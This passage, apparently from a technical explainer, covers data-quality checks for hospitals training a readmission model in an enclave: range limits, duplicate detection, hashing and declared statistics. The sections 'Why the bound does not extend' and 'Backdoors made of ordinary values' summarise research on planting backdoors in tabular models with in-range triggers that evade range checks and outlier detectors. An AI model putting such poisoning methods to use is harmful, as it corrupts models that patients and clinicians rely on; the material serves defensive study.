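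This kind of mix-up could easily occur in a collaboration between countries. About 90% of the children's weights and heights used in *Tracking of obesity among 2‐ to 9‐year‐olds in an electronic heath record* were in US units, and the researchers had to convert them to metric. Range checks can also miss the opposite mistake, kilograms entered as pounds. Two US obesity databases, described in *An electronic health record-enabled obesity database* and *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network Adult Overweight*, treat weights below 50 pounds or above about 1,000 pounds as implausible, so a weight of 80 kilograms entered as 80 pounds would pass.

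Some faults keep every value in range. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) studied one in federated learning, where data stay on users' devices and a central server receives only model updates or summaries. In its hypothetical example, a banking app reads handwriting on photographed cheques, and a software update inverts the brightness of each pixel, so that dark ink on a light background becomes light ink on a dark one. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the fault turns each value p into 1 − p, which is still in range, so a range check would pass every pixel. Reversing readmission labels also turns each value p into 1 − p.

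In the imagined app, users would start correcting many more misread characters, so the developers would know that something was wrong but not what. Augenstein and colleagues simulated the fault by inverting pixel intensities on half the devices in a handwriting dataset with 3,400 users. They trained two image generators, one on data from users whose handwriting the app read well and one on data from those whose handwriting it read badly. The generated images clearly showed the inversion, without anyone having looked at a real image.

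The privacy protection in the simulation itself was very weak. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that the method would need an app with roughly 2 million users to protect people well. *GS-WGAN* (2020) later repeated the task with better images and a privacy loss about 10,000 times lower. Both methods release artificial images for a person to inspect, which is far more information than a pass or fail verdict. The average brightness of each contributor's images would probably have been enough to detect this fault, since handwriting covers only a small part of each image.

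This fault is plausible in practice. Augenstein and colleagues note that their handwriting dataset encoded brightness in the opposite direction from a popular related dataset, so someone who combined the two without noticing would have made the same mistake.

### Limits in health networks

OHDSI's Data Quality Dashboard, a free tool for testing medical databases, has 26 types of check. *Introduction to the OHDSI DataQualityDashboard* (Sadowski, 2024) reports that these expand into more than 4,000 individual checks when applied to particular fields and measurements. For example, the tool flags prescriptions that supply more than 365 days of medicine or allow more than 24 refills.

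According to OHDSI, a value that is too high may come from a typing error in the original record, a bug in the conversion software, or a real prescription that departed from normal practice. A future date may come from a wrong date format or a time-zone problem. The tool's documentation includes a database query that displays the offending rows so that staff can investigate, but a blind check can't show those rows to the other hospitals.

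Even specialists sometimes set limits wrongly. In *Data Quality Dashboard, Control files and Thresholds*, a post on OHDSI's forum, Tajanen reported that every calcium result from her university hospital had failed. The hospital measured calcium in millimoles per litre, where normal values run from 2.15 to 2.7, but the dashboard required at least 7, which would make sense for milligrams per decilitre. She found several other tests with apparently mismatched units. One of the dashboard's maintainers replied that physicians had supplied the limits for each combination of measurement and unit, and acknowledged that some did not match their units.

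On some other checks, between 5.5% and 50% of Tajanen's records also fell outside the limits, although she could see nothing wrong with the data. She wondered whether the hospital's many seriously ill patients might explain it. The maintainer advised her to change the limits if she was confident in her measurements. That is sensible for a hospital testing its own database, but in sealed training a dishonest hospital could remove any limit its data would break. The other hospitals would therefore have to approve each change without seeing the values that prompted it.

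OHDSI warns that when a measurement and its unit don't fit together, nobody can tell from the record whether the unit, the value or the code for the measurement is wrong. It advises staff to document the problem instead of changing the unit. Code that multiplied low glucose readings by 18 would fix hospital C's export error, but it would also turn a genuine emergency reading of 15 into 270.

OHDSI has corrected several limits that caused false alarms. It switched off the maximum quantity for drug prescriptions because the default was too low for some liquid medicines. It also changed the rule against events before birth, which had been flagging events on the day of birth. If a database stores a birth at 3 p.m. and dates another event only to the day, a program may place the second event at midnight, fifteen hours before the birth.

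Tighter limits catch more errors but also flag more unusual patients. *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations in electronic health record* compared two methods on body weights from the Million Veteran Program, a US research database. One method looked for values that were unusual in the population, and the other for values that didn't fit the same patient's other measurements. The population method flagged 8.8% of weights that the patient-based method accepted, apparently because those patients really were overweight or underweight. The patient-based method flagged another 0.6% that looked normal for the population. The hospitals' readmission table has only one weight per row, so the enclave code couldn't use the patient-based method unless the hospitals added earlier measurements.

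Wide limits have the opposite problem of letting almost everything pass. The PORTAL network excluded only 0.11% of 6.3 million people for having no plausible weight, height or body-mass index. In the Florida records, 99.91% of body-mass indexes were plausible. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data from staging to the OMOP common* reports a plausibility score of 100%. These figures show that gross errors are rare in databases that people have already cleaned, but they don't measure how many of the passing values are correct. An adult's weight can be wrong by 20 kilograms and still fall within the limits.

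### Why the bound does not extend to a trained model

A mean gives every row the same small share of influence, whatever the other rows contain, but a trained model's prediction for a particular patient can depend mostly on the few training rows that resemble that patient.

Suppose 200 hostile rows share a combination of age, weight and glucose that no honest row has, and all of them carry the label 0. If a model trained only on honest rows were changed to predict 0 for that combination, with every other prediction left the same, it would fit the honest rows equally well and the hostile rows better. Training favours models that fit the data better, so it pushes towards this change. The hostile rows are only a third of 1% of the dataset, but they are the only evidence about that combination. A future patient who has it could receive a prediction of 0 even if a model trained only on honest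 rows would have put their risk close to 1.

The limits on each field don't prevent this, because nearly all the combinations they allow are absent from the data. The hospitals' limits allow 116 ages, 2,201 weights in tenths of a kilogram and 981 whole-number glucose readings, which make about 250 million combinations. The 60,000 rows can cover at most one in 4,000 of them. A cross-field rule can forbid impossible combinations, but it can't forbid every combination missing from the data, because most new patients will have one of those.

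Real models usually can't change one prediction without changing others. A large neural network has more freedom to do so than a simple model, which has few adjustable numbers and has to spread the effect of the hostile rows over many patients. But the bound doesn't hold for simple models either. Suppose the hospitals fit a straight line that predicts glucose from weight. Among the honest patients, weight has a mean of 80 kilograms and a standard deviation of 18, glucose has a mean of 110, and the two are unrelated, so the line is flat. Now let 200 of the 60,000 rows have a weight of 250 and a glucose of 600, both within the limits. The mean weight rises by 0.57 kilograms and the mean glucose by 1.6 milligrams per decilitre. But the slope of the line goes from zero to about 0.66, so the model predicts a glucose reading 33 higher for a patient who is 50 kilograms heavier. The change in slope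 depends on the spread of the honest weights as well as on m, n and the limits.

### Backdoors made of ordinary values

Experiments confirm that attackers can plant backdoors in tables without leaving the permitted ranges. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer). They used four public datasets of 100,000 to 11 million rows, covering forest types, particle collisions, loans and astronomical objects. They added a trigger to a small share of the training rows and gave those rows the attacker's chosen label. Then they measured the attack's success rate, the share of new inputs containing the trigger that the model assigned to that label.

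Some of the triggers used a value 10% beyond a field's normal range. These worked very well, but a check for that range would stop all of them. Pleiter and colleagues therefore also tried triggers that set three fields to their most common values, a combination that no clean row contained. These triggers reached a success rate of about 100% in most cases with at most 3% of the training rows poisoned. The main exception was SAINT on the astronomical data, which averaged 90%. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

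For the three hospitals, 3% of the training data would be 1,800 rows, or 9% of one hospital's contribution. Because the trigger uses common values, those rows would barely change any field's mean. Triggers that used the lowest value in each range needed even fewer rows, at most 0.4% in almost every case.

Pleiter and colleagues also tested defences, and Spectral Signatures worked best. It flags training rows that produce unusual activity inside a trained model. It separated most of the poisoned rows from the clean ones, but it did poorly on the particle-collision data and mostly failed when the attacker chose trigger values typical of the target label. Because it needs a trained model, it would also take much more computation than a range check before training.

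Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, extended the attack to cover categorical fields, such as occupation, as well as numeric ones. Their method shifts many fields at once and keeps each within the range or list of categories already present in the data, so the altered rows differ from one another instead of sharing one fixed trigger. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests across five datasets and four types of model. With 2% poisoned, it succeeded at least 97% of the time (rounded to the nearest percent) on models trained by Google's commercial Vertex AI service, which gave no warning about the data.

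General-purpose outlier detectors, which look for rows that are unusual as a whole, did no better than range limits. On a US census dataset with 520 poisoned rows, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN found 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, more than half of the clean data.

Tajalli and colleagues also repeated Pleiter and colleagues' simpler in-range attack. It succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time on the census data, depending on the model, and 24% to 99% of the time on a smaller bank-marketing dataset, but more than 93% of the time on the three largest datasets. The census data have about 33,000 rows, and the smallest of those three datasets has about 285,000. The hospitals' 60,000 rows fall between these sizes, so it is hard to predict how often the attack would succeed on them.

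CatBack worked well on the census data, but in the main experiments the attacker could read the whole training set while designing the trigger. In sealed training, hospital B can read only its own third. Tajalli and colleagues also tested an attacker with only 10% of the data. The success rate stayed between 88% and 95% on the census data and above 99% on the three large datasets, but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank data. Sealing the other hospitals' records would therefore make the attack somewhat harder on small datasets but would probably not prevent it.

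## Exact and near-duplicate detection

Range limits and cross-field rules test each row on its own, so every copy of a valid row passes. The schema's uniqueness rule doesn't catch copies with new record numbers either. To find these copies, the enclave has to compare rows with one another, either for exact matches or for near-duplicates, which are rows that differ slightly but whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

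### Matching identical records

For the readmission table, exact detection takes five steps:

1. Leave out the record number, which can differ between copies.
2. Put the other fields in a standard form, so that 68.50 becomes 68.5 and i50.9 becomes I50.9.
3. Join the fields in a fixed order with a separator between them. Without one, 7 followed by 11 and 71 followed by 1 would both read 711.
4. Hash the result.
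5. Look the hash up in a table of those already seen, and note which hospital supplied it.

The same table reveals copies within one file and copies shared by two hospitals. With 32-byte hashes, all 60,000 rows need about 2 megabytes.

Identical rows can describe different patients. Suppose ages are spread evenly over 60 years, weight and glucose follow bell curves with standard deviations of 18 kilograms and 30 milligrams per decilitre, two patients share a diagnosis code one time in 50, and 15% of patients return. If the fields are independent, about one pair of patients in 550 million matches on all six fields by chance. The 60,000 rows form 1.8 billion pairs, which should produce about three such matches, or about 30 if the hospitals recorded weight in whole kilograms.

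Conversely, one patient treated at two hospitals will rarely produce identical rows, because weight and glucose change between visits. The hospitals could add a national patient number for the enclave to compare and then drop before training. But matching by identifier alone can miss copies. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a collection of medical texts in which one document could have several identifiers.

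### Why the hashes must stay secret

The hospitals could try to find shared records without an enclave by exchanging lists of hashes. Rausch, Chatel and Lueks (2026) report in *xDup* that some humanitarian organisations do this to find people who have registered for aid twice. They point out that a small spelling difference hides a duplicate and that outsiders can recover records by guessing.

Suppose someone at hospital B knows that hospital A treated a neighbour, a 71-year-old woman, for heart failure. The permitted ranges leave 2,201 weights, 981 glucose readings and two labels, or 4.3 million possible rows. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and compare the results with A's list. If she is A's only female patient of that age with that diagnosis, the match reveals her weight, her glucose and whether she came back. An attacker who knows nothing about any patient could still try every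 possible row. With 1,000 diagnosis codes there are about a trillion, which a modern graphics card could hash in minutes.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test a guess. But the hospitals would all need the same key to compare their lists, so any of them could test guesses against the others' hashes. It is safer for the enclave to generate the key and release neither the key nor the hashes.

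The result of the comparison can still leak information. If the enclave reports to hospital B how many of B's rows also appear in hospital A's file, B can submit guesses about A's rows and see how the count changes. Rausch and colleagues consider this unavoidable in any deduplication system and recommend limiting the number of queries. In sealed training, the enclave can accept only one file per hospital and report the overlap in broad bands, such as "under 1%".

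### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Exact matching can miss most of the repetition in text. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching identified 5.81% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts as duplicates, while MinHash, a near-duplicate method, identified 31.32%.

Suppose the hospitals also contribute discharge notes. The code first cuts each note into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, three words. The Jaccard similarity of two notes with shingle sets A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either:

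J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Patient went home in stable condition" and "patient went home in good condition" have four shingles each and share two of the six distinct shingles, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Changing one word lowers the similarity much less in a longer note. A 200-word note has 198 shingles, and changing a word in the middle replaces three of them, so the similarity is 195/201, or 0.97.

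Shingles that are too short make unrelated texts look alike. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter, suggests shingles of five characters for emails and nine for research articles.

Comparing every pair of notes becomes slow as a collection grows. In the Stanford course *CS246*, Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents would take five days at a million comparisons per second. At that speed, the hospitals' 60,000 notes would take half an hour.

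MinHash speeds up each comparison by replacing a note's shingles with a short signature. The code hashes every shingle in the note and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this with, for example, 100 hash functions, and the 100 numbers form the signature. For each function, every shingle in the two notes combined is equally likely to give the smallest result. The two notes' numbers match if that shingle appears in both notes and differ otherwise. The probability of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity, and the share of the 100 numbers that match estimates it. At a similarity of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.04.

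### Banding

Banding reduces the number of comparisons. The code divides each signature into b bands of r numbers and compares two notes only if they agree on every number in at least one band. It finds these pairs by looking up each band in a table, much as it does for exact duplicates. For two notes with similarity s:

- A given band agrees completely with probability s^r.
- All b bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
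- The code compares the pair with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Take 20 bands of 5 numbers. At a similarity of 0.8, a band agrees with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328. All 20 bands fail with probability 0.672^20, or about 0.0004, so the code misses roughly one such pair in 3,000. The table compares this choice, which Leskovec uses as an example, with 8 bands of 8 numbers. The figures are the probability that the code compares the pair:

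| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 8 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.031 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.378 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.770 |

The code can then calculate the exact similarity of each selected pair, so a dissimilar pair that shares a band by chance only adds computing time. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, used this step with a threshold of 0.8, and the whole procedure removed 10.6% of the documents. However, the code never examines a similar pair that shares no band. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, used 8 bands of 8, a choice that misses 23% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8.

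Every hospital can read the agreed code, so if the code fixed the hash functions, a saboteur could adjust a copied note until it shared no band with the original. The enclave can prevent this by choosing the hash functions at random after all the files are sealed.

### Similar meanings and similar images

Shingles capture only shared wording, so they miss paraphrases such as "She was discharged in good health" and "the patient went home feeling well", which have no shingle in common. An embedding model can detect these. It is a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The code compares two lists u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when the lists, as vectors, point in the same direction.

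Embeddings can catch paraphrased copies, but they also rate some different notes as very similar. Notes on two patients who had the same routine operation may get almost the same embedding, and so may "chest pain" and "no chest pain". The hospitals also have to approve the embedding model as part of the code, and running it takes much more computation than hashing shingles.

An ordinary hash finds only image files that are identical bit for bit. A perceptual hash is designed to change little when the picture changes little. One simple version shrinks the image to a grid of 9 by 8 grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 bits. Two images count as near-duplicates if their hashes differ in only a few bits. This usually catches copies that are resized or saved in another format, but it can miss rotated or heavily cropped ones.

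Deciding what counts as a duplicate is also harder for images. *Déjà Vu* (2018) treats resized and slightly cropped images as clear duplicates, but photographs of the same painting and consecutive video frames as less obvious cases. Medical images are probably especially difficult, since chest X-rays of different people can look very similar at low resolution.

### What repetition can indicate

Most patterns of repetition have both an innocent and a dishonest explanation:

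| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Dishonest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most rows in one file appear twice | The export ran twice | The hospital padded its file to reach the agreed size |
| A few patients appear at two hospitals | They transferred or moved house | Unlikely |
| Much of a file matches another hospital's file or a public dataset | Both came from a shared regional database | The hospital submitted copied data for credit |
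| Many almost identical rows carry the same label | The software filled in default values | A saboteur repeated poisoned rows to strengthen their effect |
| Test rows also appear in the training data | The code split the data before removing duplicates | Someone planted test rows to make the model look better |

Sealing makes it hard for hospital B to copy A's records, so a hospital with nothing to contribute would more likely submit public data. The agreed code can also include hashes of well-known public datasets and check submissions against them.

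Overlap between training and test data makes a model look better than it is, because the model can recall answers instead of predicting them. If A's export ran twice and the code sets aside a random 20% of rows for testing, each of A's test rows has an 80% chance that its copy is in the training data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) cites a 61-word passage that appeared 61,036 times in the training part of a popular web-text dataset and 61 times in the validation part.

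Jaccard similarity can miss this overlap when the texts differ in length. If a patient record with 1,000 shingles includes a whole discharge note with 100, their similarity is only 0.1. Containment, the share of the shorter text's shingles that appear in the longer one, is a better measure here. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, 180 of 2,944 documents sampled for testing still overlapped by at least half with the training data on a containment test after near-duplicate removal.

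### Effects on the trained model

Repeating text in the training data makes a language model more likely to reveal it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the model produced what followed.

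One experiment varied how often the same 50 items appeared in the training data. Gemma-2-2B revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Other models needed more repetition. Gemma-3-1B, for example, revealed 8% after 20 appearances and 62% after 50. According to the literature summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025), larger models generally memorise more and need fewer repetitions.

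Removing duplicate notes would only partly solve this problem. A patient's phone number may appear in ten notes from ten real visits, and none of those notes duplicates another. Near-duplicates also add to memorisation, and *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that they are common. Of the sequences that appear 32 times in The Pile, a large text dataset, 10% have more than 32 additional near-duplicates.

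Adding calibrated noise during training protected the data much better. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. But the noise reduced accuracy on a language-understanding task from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B and from 79% to 47% for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

Repetition can also waste computation. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that was 90% unique and 10% copies of a smaller set of documents. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of copies per document, roughly 100 to 150 for their largest model, which had 344 million parameters. At that level of repetition, the model was only as good as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. The damage to their smallest model was greatest at about 1,400 copies, so fewer copies may be enough to harm larger models.

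A double export is much milder than this. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models could train on an entire dataset about four times with almost no harm to performance. But in the readmission model, a double export at hospital A would give each of its patients twice the influence of a patient at B or C.

### Legitimate repetition and disguised copies

Repeat visits can look like duplicates. A patient with heart failure who is hospitalized twice in a month will have two rows with the same age, sex and diagnosis and probably similar body weights. Both rows record real stays, and the model needs to learn from patients like this.

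Removing such rows can also distort the readmission rate. Suppose 3,000 of hospital A's 20,000 rows carry the label 1, a rate of 15%, and 1,000 of those 3,000 are first stays of patients whose second stays carry the label 0. The rate falls to 10.5% if the code keeps only the second stay of each pair, and rises to 15.8% if it keeps only the first. Admission dates would let the code recognise separate stays.

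Standard phrases cause a similar problem in text. Suppose two patients have the same knee operation, and their 200-word notes come from one template and differ only in a block of 20 patient-specific words in the middle. The block affects 22 of each note's 198 three-word shingles, so the similarity is 176/220, or 0.8, and a check with that threshold wrongly flags the notes as duplicates. Now suppose hospital B copies a note and changes eight words spread evenly through it. Each change replaces three shingles, so the similarity falls to 174/222, or 0.78, and the check misses the copy.

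Legal texts have the same kind of boilerplate. *HUKUKBERT* (2026), a paper on a language model for Turkish law, used a similarity threshold of 0.9 to remove nearly 2 million identical or very similar court documents. Some of these may have been separate cases with the same wording. The hospitals could reduce this risk by removing known template text before computing similarity.

A dishonest hospital can disguise copied table rows even more easily. Adding 0.1 kilograms to each weight defeats exact matching. The code could allow weights to differ by 1 kilogram and glucose by 5 milligrams per decilitre, but under the earlier assumptions, this raises the expected number of chance matches within hospital B's 20,000 rows from less than one to about 85. If B had padded its file with 10,000 slightly altered copies, they would still clearly raise the total, but a hundred copies would be much harder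 to spot, especially since repeat visits also produce matches.

### Comparing records inside and outside an enclave

In sealed training, one enclave can hold all the hospitals' records and compare them directly, using any similarity measure. Memory is rarely a problem now. Hashes for fifty contributors with 524,288 records each would take about 840 megabytes. Early SGX processors reserved only 128 megabytes for all enclaves together, but enclaves that protect whole virtual machines can use far more.

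Duplicate detection can also leak information through memory access patterns. Encryption hides the contents of the enclave's memory, but the machine's operator may still see which parts of memory the program uses. Identical rows lead the program to the same place in the hash table, so the operator could learn that a row in A's file matches one in B's. The code can avoid this by sorting the hashes with an algorithm that makes the same sequence of comparisons and memory accesses whatever the data, then comparing neighbouring hashes. One such algorithm, bitonic sort, needs about 4.5 million comparisons for the hospitals' rows, which should take less than a second.

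Other collaborations keep the records on their owners' computers and look for duplicates with cryptography. They can use private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they share without revealing the rest. Abadi and colleagues extended this to many parties in a protocol called EP-MPD, which uses an enclave only as a helper. Its faster version works like this:

1. Pairs of contributors agree on secret keys.
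2. Each contributor encrypts its records with every key it shares and sends the results to the enclave.
3. The enclave returns any encrypted record that it has received twice.
4. The contributors decrypt these to learn which records they share and with whom.

The enclave never sees a readable record, so watching its memory reveals little beyond how many records each pair of contributors shares. A slower version hides those numbers too. The contributors work in groups that double in size, and they delete duplicates at each stage so that the enclave needs less memory. Abadi and colleagues measured these times with 524,288 records per contributor, 30% of them duplicates:

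| Method | 10 contributors | 50 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| EP-MPD, faster version | 162 seconds | 1,160 seconds |
| EP-MPD, slower version | 1,530 seconds | 7,653 seconds |
| Separate comparison of every pair | 617 seconds | 15,974 seconds |

In *FedRW*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a helper and reported an 18- to 29-fold speedup over EP-MPD's faster version. However, they took EP-MPD's running times from Abadi and colleagues' paper instead of running both systems on the same machine, so faster hardware may explain part of the difference.

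Both protocols find only exact duplicates and assume that participants follow the rules. In EP-MPD, a dishonest contributor could keep the records it was supposed to delete, whereas in sealed training the attested code deletes them.

Private near-duplicate detection takes much longer. Rausch and colleagues' system takes three hours to compare about 2,000 new aid registrations with about 100,000 existing ones, and they estimate that an earlier method would need ten days. At a million comparisons per second, an enclave could compare the same records in about three minutes. To save time, Abadi and colleagues suggest giving similar records the same hash and then matching the hashes exactly. Rausch and colleagues tested a method of this kind on synthetic registrations, and it found 86.5% of duplicates, while their own system found 99.4%.

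### Who loses a shared record

When two hospitals hold the same record, EP-MPD deletes it from the one with the lower number in the list of participants. That is harmless if everyone benefits equally from the model, but if the hospitals share revenue in proportion to the rows they contribute, the lower-numbered hospital loses money because of its place in the list. Choosing at random for each record would be fairer. *Wieszcz-XIX* kept the longest document in each group of near-duplicates, but if the hospitals used that rule, one of them could keep its copy every time by adding a sentence to its notes.

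The hospitals can also keep one copy for training and give each holder half the credit, but a hospital that copied the record would still get half. If the hospitals publish dated commitments to their data, they can give full credit to whichever committed first, although this doesn't prove that the first hospital collected the record itself.

Ye and colleagues keep every copy but reduce its influence on training. If a record appears C times, each copy gets a weight of about 1/ln(C + 1), so two copies together count 1.26 times as much as a unique record, and ten copies count 2.9 times as much. This can work better than deletion when data are scarce. In one test on a small poetry dataset, deleting duplicates worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.84 to 3.01, while weighting them improved it to 2.66. The hospitals would still gain a little from padding their data,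 because each extra copy adds to the total weight.

If hospitals A and B submit the same stay with different labels, deleting either copy hides the conflict, and the enclave can't determine which label is right. It could drop both copies and report the number of conflicts. Separate stays by the same patient can be more informative because they can show that a label is wrong. If a patient leaves hospital A on 2 April and enters hospital B on 10 April, A may record no readmission because the patient didn't return there. With a shared patient number and the dates of both stays, the enclave could change A's label from 0 to 1.

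## Statistics declared in advance

Declared statistics are summary figures, such as the number of rows, that a contributor states before the enclave checks its dataset. If hospital A declares 10,000 rows, one per stay, but its export runs twice and produces 20,000, a row count exposes the mistake without comparing any rows. The mean weight and the readmission rate would not reveal it, because duplicating every row leaves them unchanged.

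A declaration for the readmission table might include these figures:

| Statistic | Declared value | A fault that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Record count | 20,000 | The export stopped early |
| Missing-value rate for glucose | 5% | The loader can't read some entries |
| Mean weight | 80 kg | The weights are in pounds |
| 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of weight | 57, 80 and 103 kg | One ward's scale can't record light patients |
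| Class balance (share of rows labelled 1) | 15% | The export reversed the labels |
| Histogram of age (number of patients in each ten-year band) | Twelve counts | The software stores unknown ages as 0 |

The 90% quantile is the value that 90% of the entries don't exceed.

A declaration needs several kinds of figures because each kind misses some faults. Suppose a hospital's scales cannot record more than 100 kilograms. If patients' true weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 18, about 13% of patients are recorded at exactly 100. The mean falls by only 1.2 kilograms, but a histogram of the recorded weights has a tall bar at 100 and nothing above it.

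The hospitals also have to agree on how to calculate each figure. If hospital A leaves missing glucose values out of its mean while the enclave code counts them as zero, the enclave computes 104.5 against a declared mean of 110, and the check fails although nothing is wrong with the data. A fixed file format helps. AWS's *Schema for Statistics (statistics.json file)* describes one with separate entries for each numeric column's counts of present and missing values, mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and histogram. Amazon's monitoring software computes the same figures for a baseline dataset and for the current one.

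### Marginal and joint distributions

All the figures in hospital A's declaration describe one field at a time. The next table combines two fields, sex and readmission:

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Women | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The totals give the two marginal distributions, each of which describes how the values of one field are distributed, ignoring all other fields. The four inner cells give the joint distribution, which describes how combinations of values are distributed. Swapping the two rows of inner cells, so that 2,000 men and 1,000 women returned, would leave every total the same. The number of readmitted men could be anything from 0 to 3,000 without changing a total. A declaration of these marginal distributions therefore fits 3,001 different tables, and a model trained on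 some of them would predict a higher risk for men than for women.

This can happen by accident. Suppose someone at hospital A opens the file in a spreadsheet and sorts the weight column without the others. Every weight is still in the file, so the mean, quantiles and histogram all match the declaration, but most of the weights are now listed with the wrong patients. Declaring the mean weight separately for men and women would probably expose the error. If the true means are 86 and 74 kilograms, and the rows were in no particular order by sex, both means computed from the sorted file will be about 80.

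Declaring the joint distribution of all six fields is impractical. With ten bands each for age, weight and glucose, and 1,000 diagnosis codes, the table would have 4 million cells. The hospital's 20,000 rows could fill at most one in 200 of them, and many of the filled cells would describe a single patient. Six fields form only 15 pairs, so a declaration could instead include a small table for each pair, with the diagnosis codes grouped into broad categories. These tables would still miss a fault that changes only combinations of three or more fields.

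### Fixing the data before choosing the tests

A declaration is most useful if the hospital can't change the data or the figures afterwards. The hospitals could proceed as follows, where D is the dataset, S the declared statistics, r a long random number and h a hash function:

1. Hospital A computes S from its own records.
2. It sends S to the other hospitals.
3. It publishes the commitment c = h(r, S, D), then seals r, S and D.
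4. The enclave loads the sealed contribution, recalculates c and stops if the result differs from the published value.
5. The enclave computes the statistics again from the rows it has loaded.
6. It compares them with S and releases a verdict.

Because r is random and stays secret, nobody can test guesses about the patients' records against the published hash.

The hospital should make its commitment before it learns which tests will run. Suppose the enclave also compares the hospitals' readmission rates within particular groups, such as women in their seventies with heart failure. If hospital B has invented its data and knows which groups the enclave will examine, it can make those groups look right and neglect the rest. B can read the agreed code, but the code can define thousands of possible groups and choose 20 at random after all three commitments have arrived. If B's data look wrong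 in a tenth of the groups, the chance of choosing at least one of those is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Testing every group would catch more but also raise more false alarms, and detailed results would reveal more about the patients.

Whoever operates the machine might restart the enclave until it draws a convenient set of groups. To prevent this, each hospital can seal a random number with its data and include it in its commitment. The enclave combines the three numbers to choose the groups, so restarting it with the same contributions produces the same groups, and nobody can predict them as long as one hospital keeps its number secret. A hospital that fails because of an honest mistake will need another attempt. It should have to publish a new commitment, and the other hospitals should be able to see how many attempts it has made, because a hospital could also use repeated attempts to learn what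 passes.

The enclave can keep a dataset as small as the hospitals' in protected memory from the hash to the end of training. Larger datasets often stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter a record after the enclave has measured it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, deal with this by hashing each record d together with its position i every time the program reads it. They multiply the results modulo a large prime:

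h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a training program that reads the records in random order gets the same product. Including each record's position prevents the operator from swapping records unnoticed. The enclave can also sign a statement that this product and an ordinary hash belong to the same dataset, which would connect the product to an earlier commitment.

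Chantasantitam and colleagues used the system on Intel TDX to attest the distribution of an attribute in BookCorpus, a collection of novels. With the data in protected memory, hashing and attestation added about four seconds to a computation that took more than five and a half hours. With the data on disk, the running time rose from 332 to 577 minutes.

### Three different comparisons

The enclave can compare a hospital's statistics with the hospital's own declaration, with an outside reference such as national health figures, or with the other hospitals' data. People often confuse these comparisons, but the same file can pass one and fail another:

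| File | Own declaration | National figures | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B exports weights in pounds but takes its declared mean from its database, in kilograms | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hospital B makes the same mistake and computes its declaration from the faulty export | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Hospital A sends last year's extract, which has 600 fewer rows | Fail | Pass | Pass |
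| Hospital C runs a clinic for severe obesity, and its patients' mean weight really is 125 kg | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| All three hospitals' software writes 999 for missing glucose, and they compute their declarations from the exports | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Comparing the data with the hospital's own declaration tests whether the data that arrived are the data the hospital described. Both figures should come from the same patients, so they should agree apart from rounding and any noise added for privacy. The means of two different hospitals, by contrast, will differ slightly even if both draw patients from the same population. With 20,000 rows each and a standard deviation of 18 kilograms, the means typically differ by about 0.2 kilograms, before counting real differences between the patients. Whether a comparison between hospitals can detect a given fault therefore depends on the number of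 rows and how much the values vary.

A failed comparison with national figures or other hospitals is also harder to interpret. Hospital C's obesity clinic fails both comparisons, although its data are correct and may be the most useful in the collaboration. The other hospitals could ask C to explain the difference before rejecting the file, and a declaration gives them a reason to ask before anyone has spent money on training.

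None of the three comparisons shows that the patients exist, because a hospital that invents its rows can easily declare statistics computed from them.

### What statistics add to a hash

A hash detects changes much better than any set of statistics. If someone alters a single weight by 0.1 kilograms, the hash changes completely, while the mean of 20,000 rows moves by 0.000005 kilograms. If the enclave has already confirmed the hash of D, and the hospital computed its statistics from the same bytes with the same code, the numerical comparison can't fail, so it adds nothing.

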